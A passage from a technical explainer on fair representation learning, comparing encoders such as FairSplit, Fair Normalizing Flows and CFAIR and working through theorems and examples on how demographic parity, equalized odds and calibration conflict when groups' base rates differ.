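|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 19.4 points | 1.0 | 60.5% | 78.5% | 50% |
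| CelebA photographs, "attractive" | 52.8 | 18.3 | 88.2% | 94.5% | 50% |
| UTKFace photographs, age band | 27.9 | 12.6 | 48.9% | 60.6% | 33% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 35.2 | 16.8 | 25.3% | 35.2% | 25% |

The decisions became much fairer, while measures of predictive performance fell by two to four points. On Adult, the parity gap almost disappeared. But a neural network recovered sex from the same codes with 78.5% accuracy, so Δ is at least 0.57, and a second consumer could select men and women at rates 57 points apart. The network reached 79.1% on an ordinary classifier's embedding, so FairSplit hid almost nothing from this adversary. Seven other fairness methods did no better, with accuracies of 78.6% to 80.6%.

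The pattern also held with larger models. On features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, linear adversaries scored 50% to 64% on four tasks, while neural adversaries scored 89% to 97%.

FairSplit has a proven bound on the difference between the groups' average scores, but only for a linear classifier with limited weights. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces linear dependence without entirely removing information about the group. The bound may be good enough for a company that runs one linear classifier, but a data owner who releases the Fair Space to strangers should assume that they can recover the group.

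On Adult, FairSplit hid people's sex less well than Fair Normalizing Flows (2022), with the neural adversary scoring 78.5% against 59.6%, but the two encoders worked under different conditions. FairSplit needs people's sex only during training, while the Fair Normalizing Flows encoder used seven categorical features and needed the sex of every person it encoded.

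## Which group criteria hold once the latent distributions match?

When the codes of both groups follow exactly the same distribution, every rule that a consumer builds on them satisfies demographic parity, but equalized odds and sufficiency are not guaranteed. If the base rates differ, no score computed from such codes satisfies sufficiency, and decisions satisfy equalized odds only if they carry no information about the outcome.

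### A lender with perfectly matched codes

No encoder in the experiments above reached Δ = 0 on real people, so suppose one does. In group 0, 60% of applicants would repay a loan, and in group 1, 30% would. Suppose also that the features reveal who would repay. The data owner ranks the members of each group from most to least creditworthy and releases each person's rank as the code. Ranks are spread evenly in both groups, so the codes match exactly. For 100 applicants per group, they mean the following:

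| Codes | Applicants in each group | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top band | 30 | all would repay | all would repay |
| Middle band | 30 | all would repay | all would default |
| Bottom band | 40 | all would default | all would default |

A consumer who doesn't know anyone's group approves the 45% with the highest codes, that is, the top band and the better half of the middle band:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
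|---|---|---|
| Approved | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Approved, among those who would repay (true-positive rate, TPR) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Approved, among those who would default (false-positive rate, FPR) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 15 of 70 (21%) |
| Would repay, among the approved (precision) | 45 of 45 (100%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Would repay, among the refused | 15 of 55 (27%) | 0 of 55 (0%) |
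| Wrong decisions | 15 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

The ranking within each group is perfect, so better prediction can't remove these differences.

Demographic parity holds here at any cutoff, as it must. The ratio of the two approval rates is also exactly 1, so the lender complies with the 80% rule however few people it approves. For an approximate match, the tight limit on the ratio in *Provably Fair Representations* depends on the single most revealing code. Let η be the highest share of group 1 among the people with any one code. The selection rate of group 0, divided by that of group 1, can then be as low as

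P(A = 1) · (1 − η) / (P(A = 0) · η).

Suppose the groups are equally large and, among people with one rare code, members of group 1 outnumber members of group 0 five to one. Then η = 5/6, and a consumer who selects only people with that code gets a ratio of 1/5, even if Δ is tiny.

### Why equalized odds fails

A group's selection rate s combines its base rate with its two error rates:

s = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR = FPR + π · (TPR − FPR).

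Suppose a decision satisfies equalized odds, so that both groups have the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

s₀ − s₁ = (π0 − π1) · (TPR − FPR).

Latent parity makes the left side zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must therefore equal FPR. People who would repay and people who would default then have the same chance of a loan, so the lender's decisions are no better than random selection.

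Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give the same proof in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and show it geometrically. With FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, the points a group can reach at a fixed selection rate s lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/π. The lines for two groups with different base rates π cross only at (s, s), where the decision is no better than chance.

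Their invented bank receives 8,000 mortgage applications, 6,000 from experienced workers and 2,000 from young ones. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones repay on time. The bank has three classifiers to choose from:

| | Selected, experienced / young | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
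| C | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

Bargh and colleagues observe that classifier A can count as fair by all three measures. However, it is useless because an applicant's ability to repay does not affect the chance of selection. Classifiers B and C are informative, but each must fail one of the measures.

The conflict has practical consequences in the Netherlands. When profiling is used to preselect people for investigation, the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for checking whether each group's share of those selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, prove that this check is equivalent to demographic parity and recommend comparing the groups' base rates before enforcing it. This seems sensible only if someone can measure the base rates, which requires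 reliable outcome data that agencies often lack.

How unequal do the odds have to be? For two groups with equal selection rates, the same algebra gives an exact answer:

(π0 − π1) · (TPR₁ − FPR₁) = π0 · (TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − π0) · (FPR₁ − FPR₀).

In the lender's case, the left side is 0.3 × 0.786 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.214, and both equal 0.236. So when the codes are matched, a more informative decision makes the error rates more unequal between the groups.

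Equal base rates remove this obstacle but don't guarantee equalized odds. The reversed-label map has Δ = 0 and equal base rates, but a consumer who applies group 0's rule to the map's codes gets TPR and FPR gaps close to 1, the largest possible value.

### What the statistical distance does not bound

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, call it "a common misunderstanding" that a code without group information makes predictions fair by every definition. The Fair Normalizing Flows paper contains a version of this mistake. Balunović and colleagues write that Δ gives a "tight upper bound" on demographic parity and equalized odds, and they cite Madras and colleagues for it. The cited theorem supports only the first half. For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues prove

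FPR gap + TPR gap ≤ Δ(Z | Y = 0) + Δ(Z | Y = 1),

where Δ(Z | Y = y) is the statistical distance between the two groups' codes among people with outcome y. Their adversary receives Y as well as Z, because it has to tell the groups apart among people with the same outcome. The distance between the groups as a whole does not appear in the bound.

For the lender's codes, Δ = 0, but the bound on the combined gap is about 0.93. Half of group 0's repayers are in the top band and half are in the middle band, while all of group 1's repayers are in the top band, so the distance between the groups is 0.5 among repayers. Among defaulters it is 3/7, or about 0.43. The bound is the sum of these two distances.

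A consumer can reach this bound by approving only the middle band. This rule selects 30% of each group, so it passes any audit that compares selection rates. But everyone it selects from group 0 would repay, while everyone it selects from group 1 would default.

The toy data of Balunović and colleagues could not have exposed the problem, because its groups have equal base rates and the encoder they propose for it matches the groups within each outcome class as well as overall. They also report good results for equalized odds on real data, but those results are for particular classifiers and don't bound the disparity for every classifier. The problem doesn't affect their guarantee for demographic parity.

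### Sufficiency and calibration

Sufficiency requires that a score imply the same chance of repayment in both groups. Write ηₐ(z) for the chance that a person in group a with code z repays. Averaging ηₐ(z) over everyone in the group gives the group's base rate:

Σ P(Z = z | A = a) · ηₐ(z) = πₐ.

Under latent parity, the weights P(Z = z | A = a) are the same in both groups. If η₀ and η₁ were also the same, the base rates would be equal. When the base rates differ, η₀ and η₁ must therefore differ for some codes, and the average of η₀ − η₁ over the shared distribution of codes is π₀ − π₁. In the lender example, the whole difference comes from the middle band, the 30% of applicants who repay if they belong to group 0 and default if they belong to group 1.

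The argument also covers any score R = h(Z), because such a score has the same distribution in both groups. This includes a constant score, even though it satisfies equalized odds. If everyone receives 0.45, 60% of the people with that score repay in one group and 30% in the other, which violates sufficiency. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency when base rates differ.

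Unequal base rates also put a lower bound on the calibration error. A group's calibration gap is its base rate minus its average score. Under latent parity both groups have the same average score, so their calibration gaps differ by π0 − π1, and at least one gap has magnitude |π0 − π1|/2 or more. With average scores of 0.45, the lender underestimates group 0's base rate of 0.60 by 15 percentage points and overestimates group 1's base rate of 0.30 by the same amount. If the match is only approximate, the average scores can differ by up to Δ, so the calibration gaps differ by at least |π0 − π1| − Δ.

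Precision alone is easier to equalise. A lender that approves only the best 20% of each group has a precision of 100% in both. Among refused applicants, however, 50% would have repaid in group 0 and 12.5% in group 1. A lender rarely learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it might believe that its decisions satisfy sufficiency when they don't.

### The least possible error

Matching also forces a minimum number of mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates e₀ and e₁ in the two groups satisfy

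e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π0 − π1|.

The proof takes two steps. Each false positive raises a group's selection rate above its base rate, and each false negative lowers it. The difference between the two rates is therefore at most the group's error rate, |s − πₐ| ≤ eₐ. Both groups have the same s, so

|π0 − π1| ≤ |s − π0| + |s − π1| ≤ e₀ + e₁.

The lender's error rate is 0.15 in each group. These rates add up to 0.30, the base-rate gap, which is the lowest total any classifier with equal selection rates can achieve. Any cutoff that approves between 30% and 60% of each group gives the same total but divides it differently between the groups. At 30%, every error is a refusal of a creditworthy person in group 0, and at 60%, every error is a loan to someone in group 1 who won't repay it.

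At least one group must have an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more. *Inherent Tradeoffs* gives this as a corollary, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) repeats it and warns that the figure could be large in criminal justice. Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in one group because the bound does not depend on group sizes. If group 1 is a tenth of the applicants, approving 60% of each group gives an overall error of 3%, all of it in group 1, where the error rate is 30%.

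When the codes match only approximately, Zhao and Gordon replace the right side with |π0 − π1| − Δ, the form that explained part of the lost accuracy on the Crime data. For a single classifier, replacing Δ with its parity gap makes the bound stronger.

Their experiment on the Adult data shows how loose the bound can be in practice. The base rate for high income is 31.0% among men and 11.3% among women. They trained an ordinary network and then added an adversary with increasing weight:

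| | Parity gap | e₀ + e₁ | Difference between e₀ and e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| Adversary, weight 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| Adversary, weight 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

The bound is about 0.01 in the first row and 0.17 in the last, so the networks make far more errors than parity alone requires. Between weights 5 and 50, the parity gap hardly changed but the summed error rose by 0.065, an increase that seems due more to this way of training than to fairness. Together with the overall error, these figures imply that men's error rate rose from 19.5% without the adversary to 23.6% at weight 50, and women's from 8.0% to 12.4%.

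### Equal accuracy is possible but not guaranteed

In the lender's case, both groups have an overall error rate of 15%, although their errors are of opposite kinds. The predictions therefore satisfy accuracy parity, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* presents as an alternative to demographic parity because a perfect predictor satisfies it even when the groups' base rates differ.

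Zhao and Gordon argue that matched codes help to achieve it. Their theorem limits the difference in error rates to the sum of three quantities:

1. the noise in each group, meaning the error that even the best predictor for that group would make;
2. the statistical distance Δ between the groups' codes;
3. the disagreement between the best predictor for group 0 and the best predictor for group 1.

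Matching removes only the second quantity, Δ. When Δ = 0, the groups share one distribution of codes, so any difference in base rates must come from codes that mean different things in the two groups. These codes add either noise or disagreement. The sum of the two is at least |π0 − π1|, so they can't both be small unless the base rates are close. In the lender's case, the noise is zero and the disagreement is 0.3. The limit is tight, because if the lender approves 30% of each group instead of 45%, the error rates are 30% and 0%.

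The Adult results fit this reading. The parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the difference in error rates stayed at about 0.11.

### Parity overall and within outcome classes

Since latent parity doesn't deliver equalized odds, a data owner might want codes that match both overall and within each outcome class. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that such codes contain no information about the outcome when the base rates differ. Each group's distribution of codes is a mixture of its repayers' codes and its defaulters' codes, weighted by the base rate. If the groups match within both classes, subtracting one mixture from the other gives, for every code z,

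P(z | A = 0) − P(z | A = 1) = (π0 − π1) · [P(z | Y = 1) − P(z | Y = 0)].

Overall parity makes the left side zero, so repayers and defaulters have the same distribution of codes. The earlier result for decisions is a special case, because each decision rule defines a set of codes.

Requiring equalized odds as well as parity greatly reduces accuracy. If the lender's groups are equally large, parity alone allows an overall error rate of 15%. Requiring both makes the error rate at least 45%, which the lender could achieve by refusing everyone.

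Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that this "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". That conclusion is too strong for latent parity alone. Their definition of fair features requires both kinds of matching, but many encoders, including Fair Normalizing Flows, aim only for the first, latent parity. The lender's codes satisfy latent parity exactly and still rank every applicant correctly within each group.

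#### Giving up a little of each

If an owner accepts some difference between the groups, the codes can be informative. The paper measures three distances: ε between the groups' codes overall, ρ between the groups within an outcome class (whichever class has the larger distance), and the predictive signal, which is the distance between repayers' and defaulters' codes in one group. They satisfy

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π0 − π1|.

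The paper measures distance by maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference in averages over a family of smooth test functions. But the proof uses only the identity above and the triangle inequality, so it also works for statistical distance. For a single yes-or-no decision, ε is the gap in selection rates, ρ is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, and the signal is |TPR − FPR|. If the base rates differ by 0.3 and a lender wants a signal of 0.6, ε + ρ must be at least 0.18.

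One simple rule that attains the bound takes codes that match within each outcome class and replaces a random fraction of them with one constant value. Suppose a decision based on the original codes has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. Its signal is 0.6 and its selection gap is 0.18, which meets the bound exactly. If the owner replaces a random half of the codes with the constant, the signal falls to 0.3 and the gap to 0.09, while the error rates remain equal across the groups. The owner reduces the gap by discarding information about randomly chosen applicants, which would be hard to defend to an applicant with a good record.

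For one known decision, a linear program finds the best trade-off. It sets a separate randomised threshold on an ordinary score for each group to maximise TPR − FPR, subject to a limit on ε + ρ. Hardt and colleagues used the same kind of threshold rule to equalise error rates.

#### Tests on three datasets

Matsui Smola and Smola ran the program on Adult, COMPAS and the incomes of 195,665 Californians from the American Community Survey (ACS), with white and non-white respondents as the groups. The table shows the most signal that any threshold achieves in each group, and the selection gap that the bound requires for a decision with equal error rates and the smaller of the two signals:

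| | Base-rate gap | Signal, harder group to predict | Signal, easier group | Required selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.199 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS | 0.132 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| ACS | 0.086 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, the program could equalise the error rates without reducing the signal in the group that was harder to predict. On new people, the measured unfairness was 9% above the bound's minimum on Adult and 0.5% above it on ACS. On COMPAS it was 87% above, but that test had too little power to show whether the rule lies on the bound.

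They also trained three kinds of fair encoder: an adversarial one, a variational one and the prototype model of Zemel and colleagues. Most lost considerably more fairness for their signal than the bound requires. None beat the bound, but the paper points out that this follows from algebra and is no evidence for the theorem. The comparison with the linear program also favours the program, which uses each person's group to make decisions, something a consumer who receives only codes can't do.

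### What a matched and predictive code can guarantee

Shen and colleagues are more optimistic. They call a code α-fair if Δ ≤ α, and β-discriminative if the statistical distance between the codes of the two outcome classes is at least 1 − β. When β = 0, the code determines the outcome.

If α and β are both zero, demographic parity, equalized odds and three measures of calibration all hold exactly. Each code then corresponds to the same label in both groups, so labels can't be reversed between them, and the groups must have equal base rates. For larger α and β, a small linear program gives the greatest possible violation of each criterion, which is at most a constant times the larger of α and β. The owner doesn't have to know the consumer's task when training the encoder, but the guarantee covers only tasks for which the code is predictive.

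When base rates differ, α and β can't both be small. Shen and colleagues prove a floor for β that simplifies to

β ≥ |π0 − π1| · (|π0 − π1| − α) · P(A = 0) · P(A = 1) / (P(Y = 0) · P(Y = 1)).

With groups of equal size and α = 0, this gives about 0.09 for the lender. The summed-error bound is stronger here, since it implies that β is at least 0.27, the value the ranking code attains.

The calibration measures are weaker than sufficiency. Shen and colleagues found that the largest difference between the two groups' outcome rates at any single score can be 1 even for a perfectly fair and predictive code, because one vanishingly rare score is enough to produce it. They therefore weight each score by how many people receive it. Even this weighted measure is at least half the difference between the groups' base rates for any predictor.

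Are the guarantees strong enough to use? On Adult, they trained an encoder to reconstruct people's features while matching men and women, without using income. An adversary's balanced accuracy on sex fell from 84.6% to 57.3%, and a predictor's balanced accuracy on income fell from 81.1% to 68.1%. The gaps of the income predictor became small:

| | Measured, no matching | Measured, matching | Guaranteed, matching |
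|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.177 | 0.029 | 0.146 |
| True-positive rate | 0.096 | 0.038 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 0.108 | 0.010 | 0.526 |

A guarantee of 1 allows any TPR gap, so the owner could not have promised the small gap that this predictor shows on Adult. The guarantees also depend on trained networks' estimates of α and β, and a stronger adversary could raise α.

Results were much better where the attribute and the outcome were unrelated. In photographs of simple objects, the encoder hid an object's colour almost completely. An adversary trying to predict colour reached only 50.7% balanced accuracy, while shape became slightly easier to predict. The guaranteed upper bound on the TPR gap for shape was 0.34, and the measured gap was 0.007.

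Shen and colleagues argue that tasks outside the guarantee matter less because people are unlikely to deploy an inaccurate predictor. This is the weakest part of their case, because US courts have used the COMPAS score even though the best threshold on COMPAS has a signal of less than 0.4 in either group.

### Do the conflicts belong to the encoder?

Shen and colleagues defend fair representations by replying that the incompatibility is inherent in the fairness criteria, not specific to encoders. The dispute over COMPAS supports them, because it arose even though nobody had encoded the defendants' data to match the groups. In 2016, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount, ProPublica found that the score labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, answered that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate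 in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that, when base rates are unequal, only a perfect score can be calibrated and have equal error rates. The summed-error bound also holds for a classifier trained on the original features, if it selects both groups at the same rate.

The reply does not cover failures that occur when the two groups have equal base rates. No theorem prevents an encoder from satisfying all three criteria in that case, so if the codes reverse one group's labels, the owner has chosen a bad encoder.

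An encoder also resolves the conflict for everyone who uses its codes. A consumer who knew each applicant's group could approve the top two bands in group 0 and only the top band in group 1. That rule makes no mistakes and satisfies both equalized odds and sufficiency, but it approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. A consumer with only the codes can't apply that rule, even when equal error rates matter more than equal selection rates.

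## Can matching within each outcome class deliver equalized odds?

If the two groups' codes have the same distribution among people who would repay, and also among people who would default, every decision rule that uses only the codes satisfies equalized odds. When base rates differ, matching within each outcome class usually reduces accuracy much less than latent parity does. But encoders with one bijection per group can achieve an exact match only if the outcome is equally predictable in both groups, and on real data the match has so far been approximate.

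### Matching repayers with repayers

Class-conditional latent parity requires

P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = 1) for every set S of codes and for both y = 0 and y = 1.

A decision rule on Z selects the people whose codes lie in some set S. By the formula, the rule has the same true-positive rate in both groups (y = 1) and the same false-positive rate (y = 0). Since S can be any set, equalized odds holds for every rule, and separation holds for every score. If the match is only approximate, the gap in true-positive rates is at most Δ(Z | Y = 1), and the gap in false-positive rates is at most Δ(Z | Y = 0).

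In the earlier lending example, the features reveal who would repay, which is 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The owner could spread each group's repayers evenly over the codes between 1 and 2, and its defaulters evenly over the codes between 0 and 1, instead of releasing each person's rank. A consumer who approves everyone with a code above 1 then makes no mistakes.

That consumer approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other, so demographic parity fails. Under equalized odds, the selection gap equals |π0 − π1| · |TPR − FPR|, so only an uninformative rule could eliminate it here. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* proves that the gap can't exceed |π0 − π1|, so a consumer can at most reproduce the difference between the groups' outcomes.

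The codes themselves obey a similar formula. Each group's codes are a mixture of the same two distributions, one for repayers and one for defaulters, and only the weights differ. So

Δ = |π0 − π1| · D,

where D is the statistical distance between repayers' and defaulters' codes. In the example D = 1 and Δ = 0.3, and the best adversary guesses the group with a balanced accuracy of 65%. The codes reveal the group only to the extent that they reveal the outcome.

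### The same code still means different odds

Class-conditional latent parity also conflicts with calibration within groups. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment for someone in group a with code z are

πₐ / (1 − πₐ) · p(z | Y = 1) / p(z | Y = 0).

The second ratio is the same in both groups, but the first is 1.5 for the lender's group 0 and about 0.43 for group 1. If the codes were less revealing than in the example, and one code were four times as common among repayers as among defaulters, a person with that code would have an 86% chance of repaying in group 0 and a 63% chance in group 1, so no single score could be right for both. The conflict disappears only if every code determines the outcome, which is the perfect score that Matsui Smola and Smola allow as the one exception.

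The discrepancy in log-odds is ln(1.5/0.43), or about 1.25, at every code. A consumer who knows each person's group could correct for it by adding a constant to one group's log-odds. But applying the same cutoff to everyone's corrected scores would mean applying a different cutoff to each group's codes, so the correction would undo equalized odds.

### Two adversaries

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* introduces CFAIR, a method intended to achieve class-conditional parity without bijections. CFAIR trains two adversaries, one on people with Y = 1 and one on people with Y = 0. Each adversary learns to predict the group from the code, and the encoder learns to make both less accurate. Madras and colleagues had earlier trained encoders for equalized odds using a single adversary that received the outcome as well as the code.

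Training uses the outcome only to choose which adversary receives a person's code, and the group only to check the adversaries' guesses. The trained encoder needs neither, whereas Fair Normalizing Flows still needs each new applicant's group.

CFAIR also changes the classifier's loss, so that errors on people with Y = 1 and errors on people with Y = 0 count equally, however common each outcome is. The reason is an identity for the two groups' overall error rates. If a decision satisfies equalized odds, and FNR = 1 − TPR is its false-negative rate, then

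|e₀ − e₁| = |π0 − π1| · |FPR − FNR|.

With the lender's base rates, an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups give error rates of 14% and 17%. If the FPR equaled the FNR, the two groups would have the same error rate, so equalized odds and accuracy parity can both hold even when base rates differ.

On the Adult data, CFAIR was the only method tested that achieved equalized odds. At its highest fairness weight, it brought the difference between men's and women's error rates close to zero, while the other methods left them about 12 points apart. Its total error rose considerably, because only a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income and the balanced loss gives them half the total weight. On COMPAS, where the outcomes are almost evenly split, CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other fair methods. A variant with two adversaries but an ordinary classifier loss also reduced the equalized-odds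 gap on Adult more than the single adversary of Madras and colleagues did.

These results describe the classifier that CFAIR trains together with the encoder, not how much group information a new adversary could find in the codes. Parikh and colleagues checked this for a different class-conditional adversarial network, trained on chest X-rays at eight adversary strengths. New classifiers still recovered the patient's sex within each outcome class, with a reported AUC between 0.92 and 0.96.

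### Bijections need equally predictable groups

Flows face a limit that CFAIR does not, even though they match distributions directly instead of training against an adversary. The limit arises because one shared bijection leaves statistical distance unchanged.

The owner doesn't know whether a new applicant will repay, so each group must use the same bijection for its repayers and defaulters. Let Dₐ be the statistical distance between the features of repayers and defaulters in group a. This is the largest value of TPR − FPR that any rule can reach in that group, so it measures how predictable the outcome is. Applying the same bijection to both sets of features preserves the distance, so the codes of repayers and defaulters are also Dₐ apart.

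If the codes match across groups within both outcome classes, the distance between repayers' and defaulters' codes must be the same in both groups, which requires D₀ = D₁. This condition does not depend on base rates, so even two groups that repay equally often can violate it.

For an approximate match, we can apply the triangle inequality. A path from group 0's repayers to group 0's defaulters can go through group 1's repayers and then group 1's defaulters, so

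D₀ ≤ Δ(Z | Y = 1) + D₁ + Δ(Z | Y = 0).

The same holds with the groups swapped, which gives

Δ(Z | Y = 0) + Δ(Z | Y = 1) ≥ |D₀ − D₁|.

Suppose a test score follows N(0,1) for defaulters and N(2,1) for repayers in group 0, but N(0,1) and N(1,1) in group 1. The distance between defaulters and repayers is D₀ = 0.683 in group 0 and D₁ = 0.383 in group 1, so no pair of bijections can bring the sum of the two within-class gaps below about 0.30. Leaving the scores unchanged gives gaps of 0 among defaulters and 0.383 among repayers, so even elaborate flows could reduce the sum by at most about 0.08.

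A consumer can produce an unequal result without being hostile, simply by picking the best rule for group 0, the group that is easier to predict. The rule's TPR − FPR is 0.683 in group 0 and at most 0.383 in group 1, whatever bijections the owner chose, so the TPR and FPR gaps between the groups add up to at least 0.30. With unencoded scores and a cutoff at 1, for example, the FPR is 16% in both groups, but the TPR is 84% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

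Equal distances are necessary but not sufficient for an exact match. Suppose 40% of group 1's repayers have records that no defaulter in group 1 has, while in group 0 every record occurs among both repayers and defaulters. D₀ and D₁ could still be equal, but no bijections could match the codes, because group 1's codes would still identify those 40% as repayers, and no code in group 0 could do the same. An exact match requires the groups to have the same best achievable TPR at every FPR, not just the same largest difference between TPR and FPR.

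#### Adding noise to the easier group

An encoder that doesn't have to be invertible can close the gap by making group 0 harder to predict. In the example, the owner adds normally distributed noise with variance 3 to every score in group 0 and then halves the result. The scores of group 0's defaulters then follow N(0,1) and those of its repayers follow N(1,1), as in group 1.

Equalized odds now holds for every consumer, but only because group 0 is worse off. Group 0's best balanced rule used to have a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%. It now has 69% and 31%, the same rates group 1 had all along. Parikh and colleagues warn about this effect, known as levelling down, in which a method achieves equality by making results worse for the better-off group.

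A decision-maker who knows the groups incurs the same loss. When Matsui Smola and Smola equalised error rates with randomised thresholds, any loss of predictive signal affected the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

The owner could avoid the limit by using a separate bijection for each combination of group and outcome. Repayers and defaulters in the same group would then no longer share a map, so the distance between them could change. But to choose the bijection for a new applicant, the owner would need to know the applicant's outcome, which is what needs to be predicted.

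### Testing both kinds of matching

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of matching in 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets and 60 runs on chest X-rays. Three of the tabular tasks, with sex as the protected attribute, were to predict high income in Adult, high-level occupation in the Dutch census and loan default in Taiwan. The other two were to predict reoffending in COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, and violent crime in US communities, with the Black share of the population as the protected attribute. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as the protected attribute.

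To make base rates differ more, they deleted half of the positive cases in the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch data this left base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. They used the categorical version of Fair Normalizing Flows for the tables and a continuous version for the X-rays, each at its strongest matching weight. Each cell below gives three values, for an ordinary network, latent parity and class-conditional matching, in that order:

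| | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUC for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 |
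| COMPAS | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 |
| Edema | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 |

The Dutch results show the conflict most clearly. Latent parity nearly eliminated the difference in selection rates, but it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Class-conditional matching kept almost all the accuracy and reduced the equalized-odds gap slightly, but left the parity gap close to its original size. Latent parity still left an equalized-odds gap of 0.27 with the census's natural base rates, so deleting cases didn't create the problem.

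Latent parity loses accuracy partly because of the setting used. At the strongest weight on tabular data, its flows train only to match the groups and ignore the outcome, so they can pair people whose outcomes differ. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues also tried matching only the ordinary network's scores instead of whole codes. The parity gap was just as small, and the AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.71, so about half of the lost AUC came from matching the whole code in this way. The equalized-odds gap was still 0.26, which suggests that most of the harm to equalized odds comes from demographic parity itself.

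#### Where latent parity reduced the equalized-odds gap

On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, latent parity reduced the equalized-odds gap. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which set a minimum for the gap under parity but don't require it to exceed the ordinary network's. Parikh and colleagues varied the matching weight γ for edema, and the results show what happened there:

| Weight on latent parity | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
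|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.147 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.048 |

In the test data, 31% of the men's images and 21% of the women's showed edema. For a classifier with an AUC of 0.83, TPR − FPR is typically about 0.5, so equalized odds would need a parity gap of about 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The ordinary network's gap was nearly three times that, so on average it flagged men more often than women with the same diagnosis. Matching at half strength removed most of this excess. Matching at nearly full strength reduced the gap below 0.05, which implies that the network then flagged women more often than men with the same diagnosis.

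An owner can sometimes get close to equalized odds with moderate latent parity. At γ = 0.50, the gap was almost as low as with strong class-conditional matching (0.016). But this result is for one classifier at one cutoff, and another user of the same codes could get a much larger gap.

#### How reliable are the class-conditional results?

In the main results, class-conditional matching reduced the equalized-odds gap on six of the seven tasks. It failed on Communities and Crime, where the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28 and varied widely between training runs. Parikh and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, in which one outcome class in one group had fewer than 80 communities. Any class-conditional method has this weakness, because it divides the data into four parts and must match even the smallest.

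The paper's appendix also lists results for each training run, and these contradict the main table. For Adult, the list gives equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 with class-conditional matching, against 0.08 in the main table. The listed gaps are also worse for the Dutch census (0.06–0.07 against 0.03), Taiwan (0.07–0.08 against 0.01) and COMPAS (0.12 against 0.04). The list and the table roughly agree only for Communities and Crime. If the list were correct, class-conditional matching would have made predictions on Adult much less fair than the ordinary network's and brought little benefit elsewhere. The appendix's other summaries agree with the main table, so the list may come from a different set of encoders. The list does not include the X-ray results, so they are the firmer evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

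The equalized-odds gap also depends on the cutoff. The main results use the cutoff that maximises TPR − FPR on validation data, which for Adult is a score of about 0.2. At the conventional 0.5, the gap under latent parity falls from 0.40 to 0.06 because the classifier selects very few people from either group. A small gap at one cutoff may therefore reflect only a low selection rate.

The owner must also encode new people without knowing their outcomes. A class-conditional flow can do this if it uses Y only in the training loss, to measure the mismatch separately among positives and negatives. In the formal setup of Parikh and colleagues, the encoder receives only the features, but they do not explain how the categorical version handles a new person. There is no sign that the encoder used true outcomes from the test data. Doing so would probably have made predictions suspiciously accurate,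 and the AUC never exceeded the ordinary network's.

#### The cost in calibration

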